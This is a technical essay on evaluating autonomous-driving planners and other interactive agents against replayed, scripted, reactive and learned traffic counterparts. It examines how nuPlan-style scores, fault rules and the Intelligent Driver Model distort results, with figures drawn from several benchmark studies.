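# Testing interactive agents against counterparts that cannot respond to them

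## What it means for a counterpart to respond

Driving software, delivery robots, game-playing programs and customer-service agents work among other parties with their own aims. Developers usually test such a system in simulation before release, and the simulation has to include those other parties in some form. The agent under test is the system the test evaluates; papers on driving call it the "ego" vehicle. A counterpart is any other party the agent meets in the test, such as a driver, pedestrian, teammate, opponent or customer.

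When two cars approach an unmarked crossing from different roads and would reach it at about the same moment, each driver would rather go first, but neither wants a crash, and both lose time if both stop. Human drivers resolve this by watching each other. One slows a little, and the other sees this and goes. Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Defining interactions*, call such a situation a space-sharing conflict, and they use the word "interaction" only when the conflict influences the behaviour of at least two road users. If a pedestrian waits for a car whose driver never adjusts to the pedestrian, no interaction has taken place by their definition, because only the pedestrian has adapted.

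If software drives one of the two cars and the other is a recording of a car that once drove through the crossing, only the software can adapt to the other car. Such a test does not measure interaction as Markkula and colleagues define it. According to their review, crash investigators have identified one driver's assumption that another will yield as a key factor in fatal intersection crashes, and several researchers expect overly cautious automated vehicles to cause congestion. A useful test should be able to detect both kinds of failure.

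### Levels of response

Counterparts differ in how much the agent's behaviour can influence theirs. A replayed counterpart is not influenced at all, because it repeats a recorded sequence of actions whatever the agent does. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the driving benchmark nuPlan, which offers such counterparts as "non-reactive log-replay agents". The paper also distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, the evaluator only compares the agent's outputs with what a human driver did in the recording. In a closed-loop test, the agent's outputs move its own car, so its early choices change its later situation. A closed-loop test does not require other traffic to respond to the agent, and nuPlan runs closed-loop tests with both replayed and reactive traffic.

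A scripted counterpart follows instructions written in advance, possibly with a few triggers. The training simulator of *DriveZero* (2026), a driving system, contains an example. At the start of a run, each vehicle in a 3 m wide corridor ahead of the agent has a 3% chance of becoming a candidate for emergency braking. Five times a second, each candidate has a 5% chance of starting to brake, so a candidate brakes after about four seconds on average. It slows at up to 10 m/s² until it stops. This exposes the agent to an event that is rare in recordings. But the braking starts at random, and the car ahead brakes just as hard whether the agent keeps its distance or follows too closely. Other scripts start when the agent comes within a set distance, but the agent has no influence on what the counterpart does after that.

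A reactive counterpart follows a fixed rule that bases its next action on what the agent has just done. The most common rule in driving tests is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. In *DriveZero* the IDM cars aim for a minimum gap of 1 m and a headway of 1.5 seconds. In nuPlan they follow the centre line of their lane and brake for whatever blocks it.

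Reactive rules can be richer than this. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a driving testbed in which pedestrians decide when to step onto the road. Near the curb, the probability of stepping out within a short interval Δt is 1 − exp(−λΔt). The rate λ depends on the gap to the most critical approaching vehicle, whether that vehicle is yielding, how long the pedestrian has waited, and a few other conditions. The team fitted most of the coefficients to recorded road entries, but assumed a value for the yielding coefficient because the recordings contained few cases of yielding. That coefficient describes how a pedestrian responds to a car that gives way, which is a large part of what a test of interaction should examine.

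An adaptive counterpart changes its rule of behaviour as it learns about the agent. A commuter who meets the same robotaxi every morning, and finds that it always stops, may begin to drive through without looking. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) gives this a precise form. The counterpart's policy in each episode is a fixed function of the agent's last *m* policies, where *m* is the length of the counterpart's memory. Once the agent has kept one policy for *m* episodes in a row, the response settles. A test that is shorter than this catches the counterpart while it is still learning. The formula also shows that the border between "reactive" and "adaptive" is a matter of what the counterpart remembers, the present encounter or earlier ones as well. (Work on online learning draws the border elsewhere and calls any dependence on past actions "adaptive".)

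Strategic counterparts reason about what the agent wants. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2018), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, call a party's behaviour strategic only if the party shows some concern for its own payoffs and behaves differently between at least two games that differ only in the other parties' payoffs. A driver who pushes into the crossing because a programmed car has so much to lose from a crash meets both conditions, even if he has never encountered such a car before.

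Many models of human play build this reasoning up in steps. A level-0 player does not model others and may choose at random. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. At a crossing where a crash is far worse than a delay, a level-1 driver yields to a random level-0 driver, a level-2 driver goes because level 1 yields, and a level-3 driver yields because level 2 goes. One more step of reasoning reverses the driver's choice, so it seems unlikely that any single fixed rule could represent a population of strategic drivers.

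### The score depends on two policies

Write π for the agent's policy, i.e. the rule by which it picks an action from what it has observed so far, and σ for the counterpart's policy. At each step *t* the agent takes an action aₜ and the counterpart an action bₜ. These two actions, together with the state of the world sₜ, produce a reward *r* and the next state. The agent's score is its expected total reward:

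J(π, σ) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ], where aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ) and bₜ ~ σ(· | hₜ)

Here hₜ is the history up to step *t*, including the agent's own past actions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) use nearly the same notation for a cooperative cooking game. They point out that if every other policy is given, the agent can treat the other players as "part of the environment". But each counterpart policy σ makes a different environment, so a score means little unless the reader knows which σ produced it. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, accordingly reports its results in a table with a row for each driving program and a column for each kind of traffic, including replayed cars and cars with an aggressive, normal or cautious style.

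In replay, the counterpart's action is the recorded action b̄ₜ instead of a draw from σ(· | hₜ), so it no longer depends on the history. The agent's actions still change its own position, and hence the state, but they cannot affect what the counterpart does next. The recorded person was reacting to whoever drove the recording car at the time, so a replay test scores the new policy π against reactions to an old policy.

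The same mistake appears in another form in the theory of online learning, which studies programs that choose repeatedly and learn from their losses. The usual measure, regret, is the gap between the learner's total loss and the loss of the best alternative sequence of actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, noticed that the standard formula evaluates an alternative action yₜ as fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, yₜ), where *f* is the loss that the adversary sets and the X's are the actions that the learner really took. The adversary therefore reacts to the actions really taken while the learner "secretly" plays the alternative ones, just as an agent does in replayed traffic.

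Arora and colleagues proposed policy regret instead, which uses fₜ(y₁, …, yₜ), the loss if the learner had played the alternative from the start and the adversary had reacted to it. The two measures agree when the adversary ignores past actions, but otherwise they can differ greatly. In one of the paper's examples, the adversary imposes a loss of 1 on every round after the first if the learner opened with a certain action, and no loss otherwise. A learner that opens with that action has no regret by the standard formula, because nothing it could do later would help, but its policy regret grows with every round.

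Testing against a counterpart measures J(π, σ) without changing π, whereas training changes π to raise J(π, σ). Training therefore pushes π toward a best response, the behaviour that scores highest against that particular σ. If σ has a weakness, e.g. it always brakes or (in cooperative games) the agent can lead it, the agent may learn to depend on that weakness, and a later test against the same σ will measure this dependence as skill.

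Replay can still be used for training. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes a driving program that was deliberately trained among replayed cars because its reward measured the distance to the path of the human who drove the recording car. That path would no longer have been a sensible reference if the other cars had reacted to the program. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compares training in replayed, reactive and mixed traffic. Fully reactive training improved collision results by more than 23% over replay in the first second of driving, but over the whole run the advantage seemed to shrink when the program revised its plan every half second. Which traffic to train in is thus an empirical question, and the answer should not determine the choice of counterpart for the final test.

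### A crossing in numbers

Suppose the agent at the crossing receives +1 if it goes and the other driver yields, −10 if both go, 0 if only the other driver goes, and −0.5 if both yield. Three possible policies are "always go", "always yield" and "check first". Under "check first", the agent loses 0.1 to find out what the other driver is doing, then goes only if the other driver yields.

If a share *p* of drivers yield, "always go" scores 11*p* − 10 on average, "check first" scores *p* − 0.1, and "always yield" scores −0.5*p*. The table gives the scores against four counterparts.

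| Counterpart | Always go | Check first | Always yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that always yields | 1 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Mixed drivers, 85% of whom yield | −0.65 | 0.75 | −0.425 |
| Recording of a driver who went | −10 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Driver who brakes for any car that enters, and otherwise goes | 1 | −0.1 | 0 |

Each of the three policies scores best in at least one row, although the road, the payoffs and the policies are the same throughout. The response gap is the change in an agent's score when only the counterpart's way of responding changes. When the mixed drivers replace the script, "always go" loses 1.65 points and "check first" loses 0.15.

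Comparing these two rows reveals the first of four errors, rewarded assumed deference. An agent assumes deference when it relies on others giving way, and this reliance shows only when they don't. Against the script, checking loses 0.1 points, so a developer who picks the top scorer will pick the car that never looks. Against the mixed drivers, "always go" scores lower than even "always yield". It beats "always yield" only if more than about 87% of drivers yield, and "check first" only if more than 99% do. A few encounters in which the other driver yields cannot establish a figure that high. Even if the true share is 85%, ten drivers in a row will all yield about one time in five. A recording can mislead in the same way as the script. If the recorded driver gave way because a human had edged forward and caught his eye, an agent that drives in without looking still gets the point.

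In the last row of the table, "always go" also scores 1, but this time because the agent forces the other driver to brake when he would otherwise have gone. This is exploitation of yielding, and a test rewards it whenever the score omits the other party's losses. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how it arises by simulating a robot car that knows the human driver's cost function and expects the human to make the best reply to whatever it does. When the car minimised only its own cost, it merged with a small gap or turned left at once, and the human had to brake.

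Their remedy was to penalize the car for inconveniencing the human, with inconvenience defined as max{0, C − C_alt}, where C is the human's cost given what the car does and C_alt is the human's cost in some better alternative. With this penalty, the car left a larger gap or waited in the middle of the intersection until the human had passed. Its behavior depended on the alternative chosen. When the human wanted to turn right in front of the robot car, the car gave way if the alternative was an empty road, but went first if the alternative was the car holding its speed. Scoring exploitation therefore requires deciding what the other driver was entitled to expect.

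False blame lowers the agent's score. If we replace the driver in the last row of the table, who would have braked, with a recording of a day when he had no reason to, the recorded car drives into the agent. The score of "always go" then falls from 1 to −10 because of a crash that a person would have avoided. Karnchanachari and colleagues list fewer "false collisions" of this kind as one benefit of reactive cars. Li and colleagues found that replayed traffic inflated collision rates but under-counted the collisions that the agent itself caused. These two distortions do not cancel out, and subtracting a fixed number of crashes cannot correct for them. False blame also does not mean that the agent drove well. An agent that enters in front of a driver with the right of way still forces him to brake, and an accurate test would count that lesser fault against it instead of a crash.

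The third row also ranks "always yield" first, with a score of 0. The fourth error is hidden passivity, in which an agent's hesitation goes undetected because its delay disturbs nobody. A recorded driver is never confused when the car opposite stops, and never stops too out of politeness. Recorded cars behind the agent do not queue. They either run into it, which produces false blame, or happen to be elsewhere, in which case the delay has no visible effect. The nuPlan metrics include the agent's own progress along its route, so a car that never moves loses points, but none of them measures the time that other road users lose.

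### When a recording is enough

Replay is legitimate when the counterpart would not have noticed or cared about what the agent did differently. In the notation above, σ would still have produced the recorded actions under the new history. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) contrasts weather prediction, where nothing reacts to the forecaster, with the stock market, where competing traders do. Much road traffic, such as the cars on the far side of a motorway barrier, is closer to the weather. The condition fails almost by definition at a crossing. Replay is not legitimate merely because a counterpart is hard to model. Karnchanachari and colleagues replay pedestrians and cyclists even in their reactive tests, arguing that such people are often uncooperative and hard to model, but a pedestrian at the curb certainly notices an approaching car.

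Between these extremes, one can try to measure how much the counterparts would have noticed the agent's actions. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) did this for a simulated stock market by placing single orders into a replay of real trading. The orders ranged from half to ten times the volume on offer at the best price. The smallest hardly moved the price, so they would have given other traders little to react to. Larger orders made the price jump, then drift back toward its recorded course, because the historical orders kept arriving unchanged.

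They then repeated the exercise with 100 simple trading programs that did take account of the current price. Each simulation ran twice with the same random numbers, once with the large order and once without it, so the order caused any difference between the runs. This time the price settled at a new level. Balch and colleagues do not claim to know which market is more realistic, because nobody can rerun a real one without the order. But the lasting effect agrees better with existing models of how large trades move prices. The paired design also works in other fields. If the counterparts act the same way in both runs, and the model of them is good, a recording would have worked as well.

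That proviso matters because most such models are themselves built from recordings. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that behaviour recorded under one policy may not persist under another, since people adjust their decisions when the policy changes. For example, the historical link between high inflation and low unemployment could break down once a central bank tried to exploit it and firms came to expect the inflation. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes a related point about a car turning left. Waiting, creeping forward and accelerating each draw different responses from others, and a model can predict what follows each action without establishing how people would respond to an action that nobody took. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated traffic, provides some evidence of this problem. It reports that when the automated vehicle left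 its recorded path, models trained to imitate recorded driving caused far fewer collisions than plain replay, but still collided with the vehicle markedly more often than when it kept to the recording.

The 85% share in the crossing example is open to the same objection. Suppose researchers measured it among human drivers, most of whom check before they go. If cars that always yield became common, other drivers could learn to go every time, and *p* would fall toward zero. The score of "always yield", which is −0.5*p*, would then rise from −0.425 to 0, even though the car would not get across until the traffic cleared.

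## Traffic replayed from recordings

Developers like recorded traffic because they don't have to invent the other drivers' behaviour. The nuPlan benchmark, which several later studies build on, uses such recordings. Karnchanachari and colleagues collected 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Software then converted the sensor data into a track for each road user, giving its size, position, heading and speed at each moment.

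### How a run works

A run begins at one moment of a recording. The simulator puts the agent's car where the car that made the recording was, and every other road user at its recorded position. It passes this scene and a map to the planner, the part of a driving program that decides where the car should go next. The planner returns a trajectory, a list of positions and headings for the coming seconds.

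A controller works out the steering and acceleration that would follow the trajectory most closely. A simple vehicle model, which treats the car as a bicycle with one front and one rear wheel, then computes where those commands take it. If the simulator placed the car directly on the planned positions, a planner could gain points with movements that no car can make. In the non-reactive mode, the simulator moves every other road user to its recorded position for the new time, even if the agent's car is in the way. The planner then plans again from the new scene, and the cycle repeats until the run ends.

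At first the scene is an almost perfect copy of a real one. Suppose the agent then drives at 8 m/s where the human drove at 10 m/s. After five seconds, the agent is 10 m behind the human's recorded position. A replayed car that followed the human at a distance of 10 m has now reached the agent's rear bumper, although a real driver would have had time to slow down.

In nuPlan's reactive mode, vehicles start from their recorded positions and speeds and then follow the IDM rule. (A later variant, *nuPlan-R* (2025), replaces that rule with learned driving models.) Pedestrians and cyclists still follow their recordings, so a pedestrian steps off the curb at the same second whether the agent stops or speeds up. In scenes where the car has to wait for a pedestrian to cross, the best of four baseline planners scored 0.30 out of 1 with replayed vehicles and 0.38 with reactive ones, compared with 0.73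 and 0.76 over all scenes. These figures do not show how much of the difference comes from poor driving and how much from pedestrians who never adjust.

### The score and the fault rule

At the end of a run, nuPlan gives the agent a score between 0 and 1:

score = (C × D × P × L) × (5T + 5R + 4V + 2K) / 16

The factors in the first bracket penalize serious failures, and any of them can reduce the whole score to zero. C is for avoiding at-fault collisions, D for staying on the drivable area, P for making at least a minimum of progress, and L for keeping out of oncoming traffic. The second bracket is a weighted average of less serious matters: T for keeping enough time to collision, R for progress along the route, V for obeying the speed limit, and K for the passengers' comfort.

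R is the agent's progress divided by the human's in the same scene. If 40% clears the minimum for P, an agent that commits no fault but covers only 40% of the human's distance still scores (5 + 2 + 4 + 2)/16, or about 0.81. Karnchanachari and colleagues note that their metrics reward conservative driving.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) argues that score terms based on the recorded human driver penalize a planner for diverging from that driver, however well it drives. Switching to reactive traffic does not remove this bias and may make it worse, because the human's path becomes harder to follow the more the traffic reacts.

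C counts only collisions that are the agent's fault. Under nuPlan's rules, the agent is at fault if it hits a stopped road user, something in front of it, or a vehicle in the next lane while changing lanes. It is not at fault if it is hit from behind or while standing still. An at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist sets C to 0, and one with a single object such as a traffic cone sets it to 0.5. T also ignores vehicles behind the agent, so a replayed car that drives into the agent's rear does not lower its score.

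This is a sensible fix for a test in which the car behind cannot brake. But the rule considers only the cars' positions and motion at impact, not whether either driver could have prevented the crash. The agent gets all the blame if it pulls into a crossing and hits a recorded car whose driver would have slowed for it, but none if it stops for no reason and a car runs into it.

### What changes when the car behind can brake

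Li and colleagues measured how many of the collisions in a replay test come from the replay itself. They took four published driving programs that plan from camera images (one also uses laser scans) and ran them in 55 scenes rebuilt from recordings. Each scene had three slightly different starts, and episodes lasted up to 12 seconds. They ran every episode once with replayed vehicles and once with reactive ones. Four episodes failed for technical reasons, which left 656 pairs.

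A reactive vehicle in the AETHER testbed keeps to its recorded path and speed until the agent or another vehicle blocks that path. It then brakes according to the IDM formula, and once the way is clear it catches up with its recorded timetable. AETHER's fault rule is a little stricter than nuPlan's. Every collision counts against the agent unless the agent was moving slower than 0.1 m/s or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

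With replayed traffic, between 39% and 47% of episodes ended in a collision, depending on the program. The table shows the number of episodes with each kind of collision.

| Program | At fault, replay | At fault, reactive | Not at fault, replay | Not at fault, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
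| All | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

Under replay, 98% of the collisions that the rule did not blame on the agent were rear-end collisions. The agent had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the preceding two seconds in only 6% of cases, and it was stationary in 10%. In a typical case, the agent drove more slowly than the human had, and the recorded car behind it kept its speed and hit it after 5.75 seconds. When that car could react, it braked, and the episode ran to its time limit.

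The fault rule worked well as a filter. Nearly all the collisions it excused, 195 out of 656 episodes, disappeared once the following cars could brake. Without such a rule, a replay test would have recorded mostly crashes of this kind and ranked programs largely by how closely they kept to the human's speed.

The at-fault column is harder to interpret. At-fault collisions rose from 113 under replay to 139 in the reactive mode, which is why the team claims that replay under-counts them. But the difference per episode was +0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10, so the data are compatible with no change. The reactive mode also adds vehicles when fewer than five are moving near the agent, which gives the programs more vehicles to collide with.

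The experiment also does not settle how often the rule blames an agent for a crash that a real driver would have avoided. The crash total did not fall in reactive traffic, but this may be because AETHER's vehicles brake only for something already on their path. A human who sees a car edging toward a crossing may slow down well before that.

In these tests, camera-based programs also get their images from the recording, and the images get worse as the car strays from the recorded path. Li and colleagues flagged each step where the car's position or heading was too far from that path for the images to be reliable. In reactive traffic, 64% of the at-fault collisions happened at unflagged steps. They report the other 36% separately, since bad images may have contributed.

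They also say they have not tested whether their reactive traffic resembles real driving. Its vehicles never change lanes, and the pedestrians in this comparison were still replayed. The choice of traffic model clearly matters. When the team replaced the usual traffic with three plain IDM cars, about half of the episodes changed from collision to no collision or the reverse, compared with 5 to 6% when they repeated a run. The substitution changed both the number of cars and their behaviour, so it cannot isolate the effect of either. The 9 remaining collisions should be read as a result for one kind of follower, which nearly always brakes in time. The programs still ranked in the same order in both modes, although adjacent programs were too close to separate.

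Recordings cannot show how people would react to an untried action, so *ReactDrive* (2026), which presents a system for generating traffic video, used human judges. The judges compared pairs of generated scenes without knowing which system had made them, and preferred the other road users' reactions in *ReactDrive*'s scenes in 96% of the comparisons. Judges can recognize an implausible reaction, but their approval does not show how often real drivers would react that way.

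### The passivity that replay concealed

Researchers had seen the false rear-end collisions five years earlier. In *SimNet*, Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on 1,000 hours of recordings to choose the speed and steering of all the other vehicles, one step at a time. To test whether the network reacted, they put a stationary car in front of a moving one. The replayed vehicle always hit the stationary car, while the vehicle controlled by the network avoided a collision in 97% of scenes.

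In tests, a planner that had learned to drive by imitating humans had 60 rear collisions among replayed vehicles and 2 among SimNet's. Cases of passivity, in which the planner failed to move when it should have, rose from 32 with replayed vehicles to 124 with SimNet's.

The researchers found two kinds of collision among the 60 rear collisions. In some, the agent had driven slightly slower than the human, as in AETHER's typical case. In others, the agent had failed to set off at a green light, and the recorded car behind had driven into it. The second kind reveals a real fault in the planner, even though the collision is unrealistic. If rear-end collisions are never counted against the agent, this fault is ignored along with the first kind.

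However, the passivity count had risen by 92, more than all the rear collisions together. Bergamini and colleagues found that the planner would not start at an intersection while the cars around it stood still. In its training data, neighbouring cars usually began to move at about the same time as the human driver, and the planner had apparently learned to treat their movement as a signal to start. This is an example of "causal confusion", in which a program that imitates people learns to respond to something that merely accompanies their decisions. In replay, the neighbouring cars always set off at their recorded times, which gave the planner the signal it needed.

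In the crossing example, the agent hesitated, but the recording hid the consequences. Here, the recording kept the planner from hesitating at all. The planner drove off on time in the replayed run, so neither a stricter fault rule nor a heavier weight on progress could have exposed the problem.

The figure of 124 may still be too high, because SimNet also learned by imitation and Bergamini and colleagues confirmed that it has the same weakness. In some of the passive cases, the planner and the simulated cars could therefore all have been waiting for each other. Human drivers would usually go when the light turned green.

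### The case for leaving reactions out

Reactive tests take a lot of computation, and for camera-based programs they require artificial images. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test that needs much less computation. A standard nuPlan run lasts 15 seconds and calls the planner ten times a second. NAVSIM calls it once, with real camera images, and makes it follow the resulting trajectory for four seconds while the other road users follow their recorded tracks. The score multiplies a collision factor and a drivable-area factor by a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort, much as nuPlan's does. A planner can take a different path from the human driver and still score well if the path is safe.

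The NAVSIM paper checks whether such a short test is informative by scoring 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners in 396 scenarios. NAVSIM's score agreed better with nuPlan's closed-loop score than nuPlan's own open-loop score did, and this held for each of the five types of planner. A developer choosing among dozens of candidates can save a lot of computing by comparing them with NAVSIM.

But the closed-loop scores in this comparison came mainly from runs with replayed traffic. Switching to IDM vehicles had little effect on the correlation, and Dauner and colleagues suggest this may be because the two modes are similarly difficult. Neither mode includes drivers who decide whether to give way based on how the agent approaches, so agreement between the two cannot show that either measures how well an agent handles such drivers.

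The short horizon does not avoid the problem either. A car at 10 m/s covers 40 m in four seconds, which is often the whole approach to a crossing, and AETHER's pedestrians need only 0.6 seconds to notice a change in a car's movement, so there is time for several exchanges. The agent also cannot take part in these exchanges in NAVSIM, because it receives no new information after its first look. This rules out "check first", the policy that did well against mixed drivers in the crossing example, since that policy requires the agent to look again before it goes.

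Dauner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend that developers also use a closed-loop simulator. A program with three front cameras scored 83.8 out of 100, while programs with cameras all around the car scored 83.4 and 84.0. The researchers suspect that side and rear views are of little use in this test because its fault rule ignores certain collisions from behind. If so, a developer who optimizes for this score has little reason to make the car watch the traffic behind it.

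Two tests whose scores correlate well across many planners can still rank a particular pair in opposite orders. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) compares versions of the same driving programs on matched scenes. For ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive, the versions that scored higher in the open-loop test scored lower in closed-loop runs with replayed traffic. With the smaller ReCogDrive model, the number of scenes with an at-fault collision rose from 15 to 63, and the number in which the car left the drivable area rose from 42 to 99. In the comparisons repeated with reactive traffic, one program's score fell from 0.766 to 0.408. Since the decline appeared in both kinds of traffic, the likely cause is the program's own small errors, which accumulate when each plan starts from where the last one left the car.

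Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, designed a test for such errors that still needs no continuous simulation. The first of its two stages resembles NAVSIM. For the second, they prepared camera images in advance from viewpoints around the place where the human had arrived after four seconds. The viewpoints are 0.5 m apart sideways and 5 m apart along the road. The planner has to produce a new plan from each, and the final score is

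s = s₁ × Σᵢ wᵢ s₂ᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

Here s₁ is the first-stage score, s₂ᵢ is the score from viewpoint *i*, and dᵢ is the distance between that viewpoint and the end of the planner's first plan. The weights wᵢ add up to 1, and σ sets how quickly they fall with distance. A planner that drifts a metre to the left gets most of its second-stage score from viewpoints about a metre to the left, where it has to recover to score well.

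Across 83 planners, this score explained 80% of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop scores (R² = 0.8), compared with 70% for the best single-stage test. Computing it takes about 13 planner calls per scene, while an eight-second closed-loop run takes 80. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the score predicts performance on real roads.

Vehicles in this test react according to the IDM rule, while pedestrians follow their recordings. However, the test cannot carry the consequences of an encounter from the first stage into the second. Suppose one planner forces another car to brake, a second planner waits for a gap, and both end up near the same spot. They then face the same prepared scenes with nearly the same weights. The driver whom the first planner cut off is no closer, slower or less willing to yield than if that planner had waited. Pseudo-simulation therefore seems well suited to testing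 how a planner recovers from its own mistakes, but poorly suited to testing how it treats other road users.

*DriveMLP* trains its car in replayed traffic, rewarding it for staying close to the human driver's position and speed. It ends the episode with a penalty if the car leaves the road, overlaps another road user or strays too far from the human's path. This is a practical version of the condition for legitimate replay, because it discards situations to which the recorded people would probably have responded differently.

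The resulting program coped with reactive traffic better than its competitors. On a standard set of nuPlan scenes, its score fell from 90.4 out of 100 with replayed vehicles to 86.5 with reactive ones, a response gap of 3.9 points. Flow Planner, which learned by imitation without driving in a simulator, started at the same level but lost 7.1 points. PLUTO, another imitation-based planner, lost 10.8. The researchers suggest that such planners rely on patterns in the other cars' recorded movements that no longer hold once those cars react. SimNet's planner, which waited for its neighbours to move, had this kind of problem. *DriveMLP* practised correcting its own errors and may have learned to rely more on its own speed and steering.

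That is good evidence that training in replay need not make a program dependent on replay, but it is weaker evidence about negotiation. Suppose the human in a recording crossed first because the other driver let him. The program earns the most reward by crossing at the same moment. If it waits, the other driver still doesn't go, and the episode ends once the program has fallen too far behind the human. In this scene, the program never meets a driver who insists on going first, so it could learn to count on the other driver yielding. The reactive test probably would not reveal this habit, because nuPlan's vehicles brake for whatever blocks their lane.

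## Simulated traffic that yields too easily or in only one way

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls the vehicles in nuPlan's reactive mode. It comes from a study of congestion that the physicists Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published in 2000. Many driving benchmarks use IDM, so its omissions affect a large share of published scores.

### The formula and a lane change

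Under the IDM, a car accelerates at

dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would like, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, and a the maximum acceleration. The exponent δ, usually 4, makes the acceleration fade as the car approaches v₀. The gap the driver wants is

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

where s₀ is the gap at a standstill, T the headway in seconds, Δv the speed at which the car is closing on the one ahead, and b a comfortable rate of braking. On an empty road, the last term in the bracket is close to zero and the car speeds up to v₀. As the gap shrinks, this term takes over, and because of the square, halving the gap makes it four times as large.

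Suppose a simulated car in the left lane is travelling at 12 m/s with a desired speed of 15 m/s, and that s₀ = 1 m, T = 1.5 s, a = 1 m/s² and b = 2 m/s². The agent is a little way ahead in the right lane, travelling at 10 m/s, and starts to drift left with its indicator on. The formula doesn't take the next lane into account, so the simulated car keeps accelerating at about 0.6 m/s².

Then the agent crosses the line, 10 m in front. It is now the vehicle ahead, so the desired gap is 27.5 m and the formula gives braking of 7 m/s², close to an emergency stop. A human who noticed the indicator could have slowed to 10 m/s beforehand, matching the agent's speed. With the same 10 m gap, the formula would then give braking of only 1.8 m/s².

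The agent loses no points for causing this, because nuPlan's score ignores the discomfort and danger to the car behind. The agent has also made progress by reaching the faster lane. A planner tuned for this score can come to exploit yielding by relying on gaps that are too small. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) warn of this in *When Planners Meet Reality* and set out to measure how much IDM traffic distorts the scores.

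The same formula also puts a considerate planner at a disadvantage. In heavy traffic, human drivers often signal, edge over and wait for someone to make room. An IDM car never makes room for a vehicle beside it, so a planner that signals and waits falls behind. *nuPlan-R* shows a similar problem at a junction, where a turning IDM car keeps strictly to the centre line of its lane and overlaps the agent's path. A car controlled by a learned model shifts its turn to avoid the conflict. IDM traffic therefore yields readily to an agent directly in front of it but barely reacts to one anywhere else.

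### Learned traffic in place of the formula

Hagedorn and colleagues replaced the IDM cars with SMART, a model trained to imitate recorded traffic. SMART works much like a language model. Its designers cut recorded movements into half-second pieces, collected 1,024 typical ones into a vocabulary, and trained a neural network to predict each vehicle's next piece from the map and the last second of movement. Every half second in the tests, the network used the current scene to assign each vehicle the most probable piece. A SMART car can change lanes, turn round or stop at the roadside, and its next move depends on vehicles on all sides.

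The team ran 13 planners, plus a replay of the human driver, in both kinds of traffic on two standard sets of nuPlan scenes. Val14 contains 1,090 mostly ordinary scenes. Test14-hard contains 280 scenes, chosen by running PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, on 100 candidate scenes of each type and keeping those on which it scored lowest.

On Val14, most planners lost between two and eight points out of 100 when SMART traffic replaced IDM traffic. CaRL, the best planner, fell from 93 to 90; PDM-Closed fell from 93 to 89; and Urban Driver, an early learned planner, fell from 51 to 43. Time to collision, progress, comfort and at-fault collisions worsened most, while planners kept to the road and the speed limit almost as well as before. This is consistent with IDM cars leaving large gaps and giving way early.

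The scores fell less, and in some cases rose, in scenes with several lanes, such as lane changes and turns at traffic lights. The most extreme case was a planner that itself drives by the IDM formula, whose score rose by up to 12% in some types of scene once the other cars could respond to it. When this planner drives among IDM cars, neither it nor they take account of the next lane, so vehicles appear in front of each other without warning. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic makes planners look better overall than they are but hides some of their ability to interact.

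They also conclude that imitation-based planners lose the most points in easy scenes and rule-based planners in hard ones. The evidence about rule-based planners is weak because their average comes from only two planners, and one of them produced the whole trend. That was the simple IDM planner, which lost seven points on Test14-hard and none on Val14. The other, PDM-Closed, lost less on Test14-hard (two points) than on Val14 (four).

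The replayed human is a useful check on the traffic itself. On Val14, the human scored 94 with replayed traffic, 80 with IDM traffic and 76 with SMART traffic. The human's driving was the same each time, so the scores fell because other cars did things the human had not faced and could no longer adjust to. Some of this is unavoidable, since a realistic simulated driver may reasonably go first where the recorded one waited. A fall of four points under SMART is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a fault in a planner.

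### Dense lane changes

The largest changes came in scenes from interPlan, a set of altered nuPlan scenes in which the agent has to change lanes to follow its route. The scenes have added vehicles that produce low, medium or high traffic density, with ten scenes at each level. The table gives the scores of five planners, first with IDM and then with SMART traffic.

| Planner | Low density | Medium density | High density |
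|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 |
| DTPP | 65 → 58 | 66 → 56 | 73 → 24 |
| CaRL | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 |
| GameFormer | 16 → 30 | 47 → 47 | 28 → 37 |
| Diffusion Planner | 40 → 21 | 21 → 40 | 16 → 27 |

DTPP searches through its own possible moves and predicts how others would respond to each. CaRL learned by trial and error among IDM cars in nuPlan's simulator, which seems to be why its score fell from 66 to 29 at high density. The scores of two other learned planners fell from 61 to 0.

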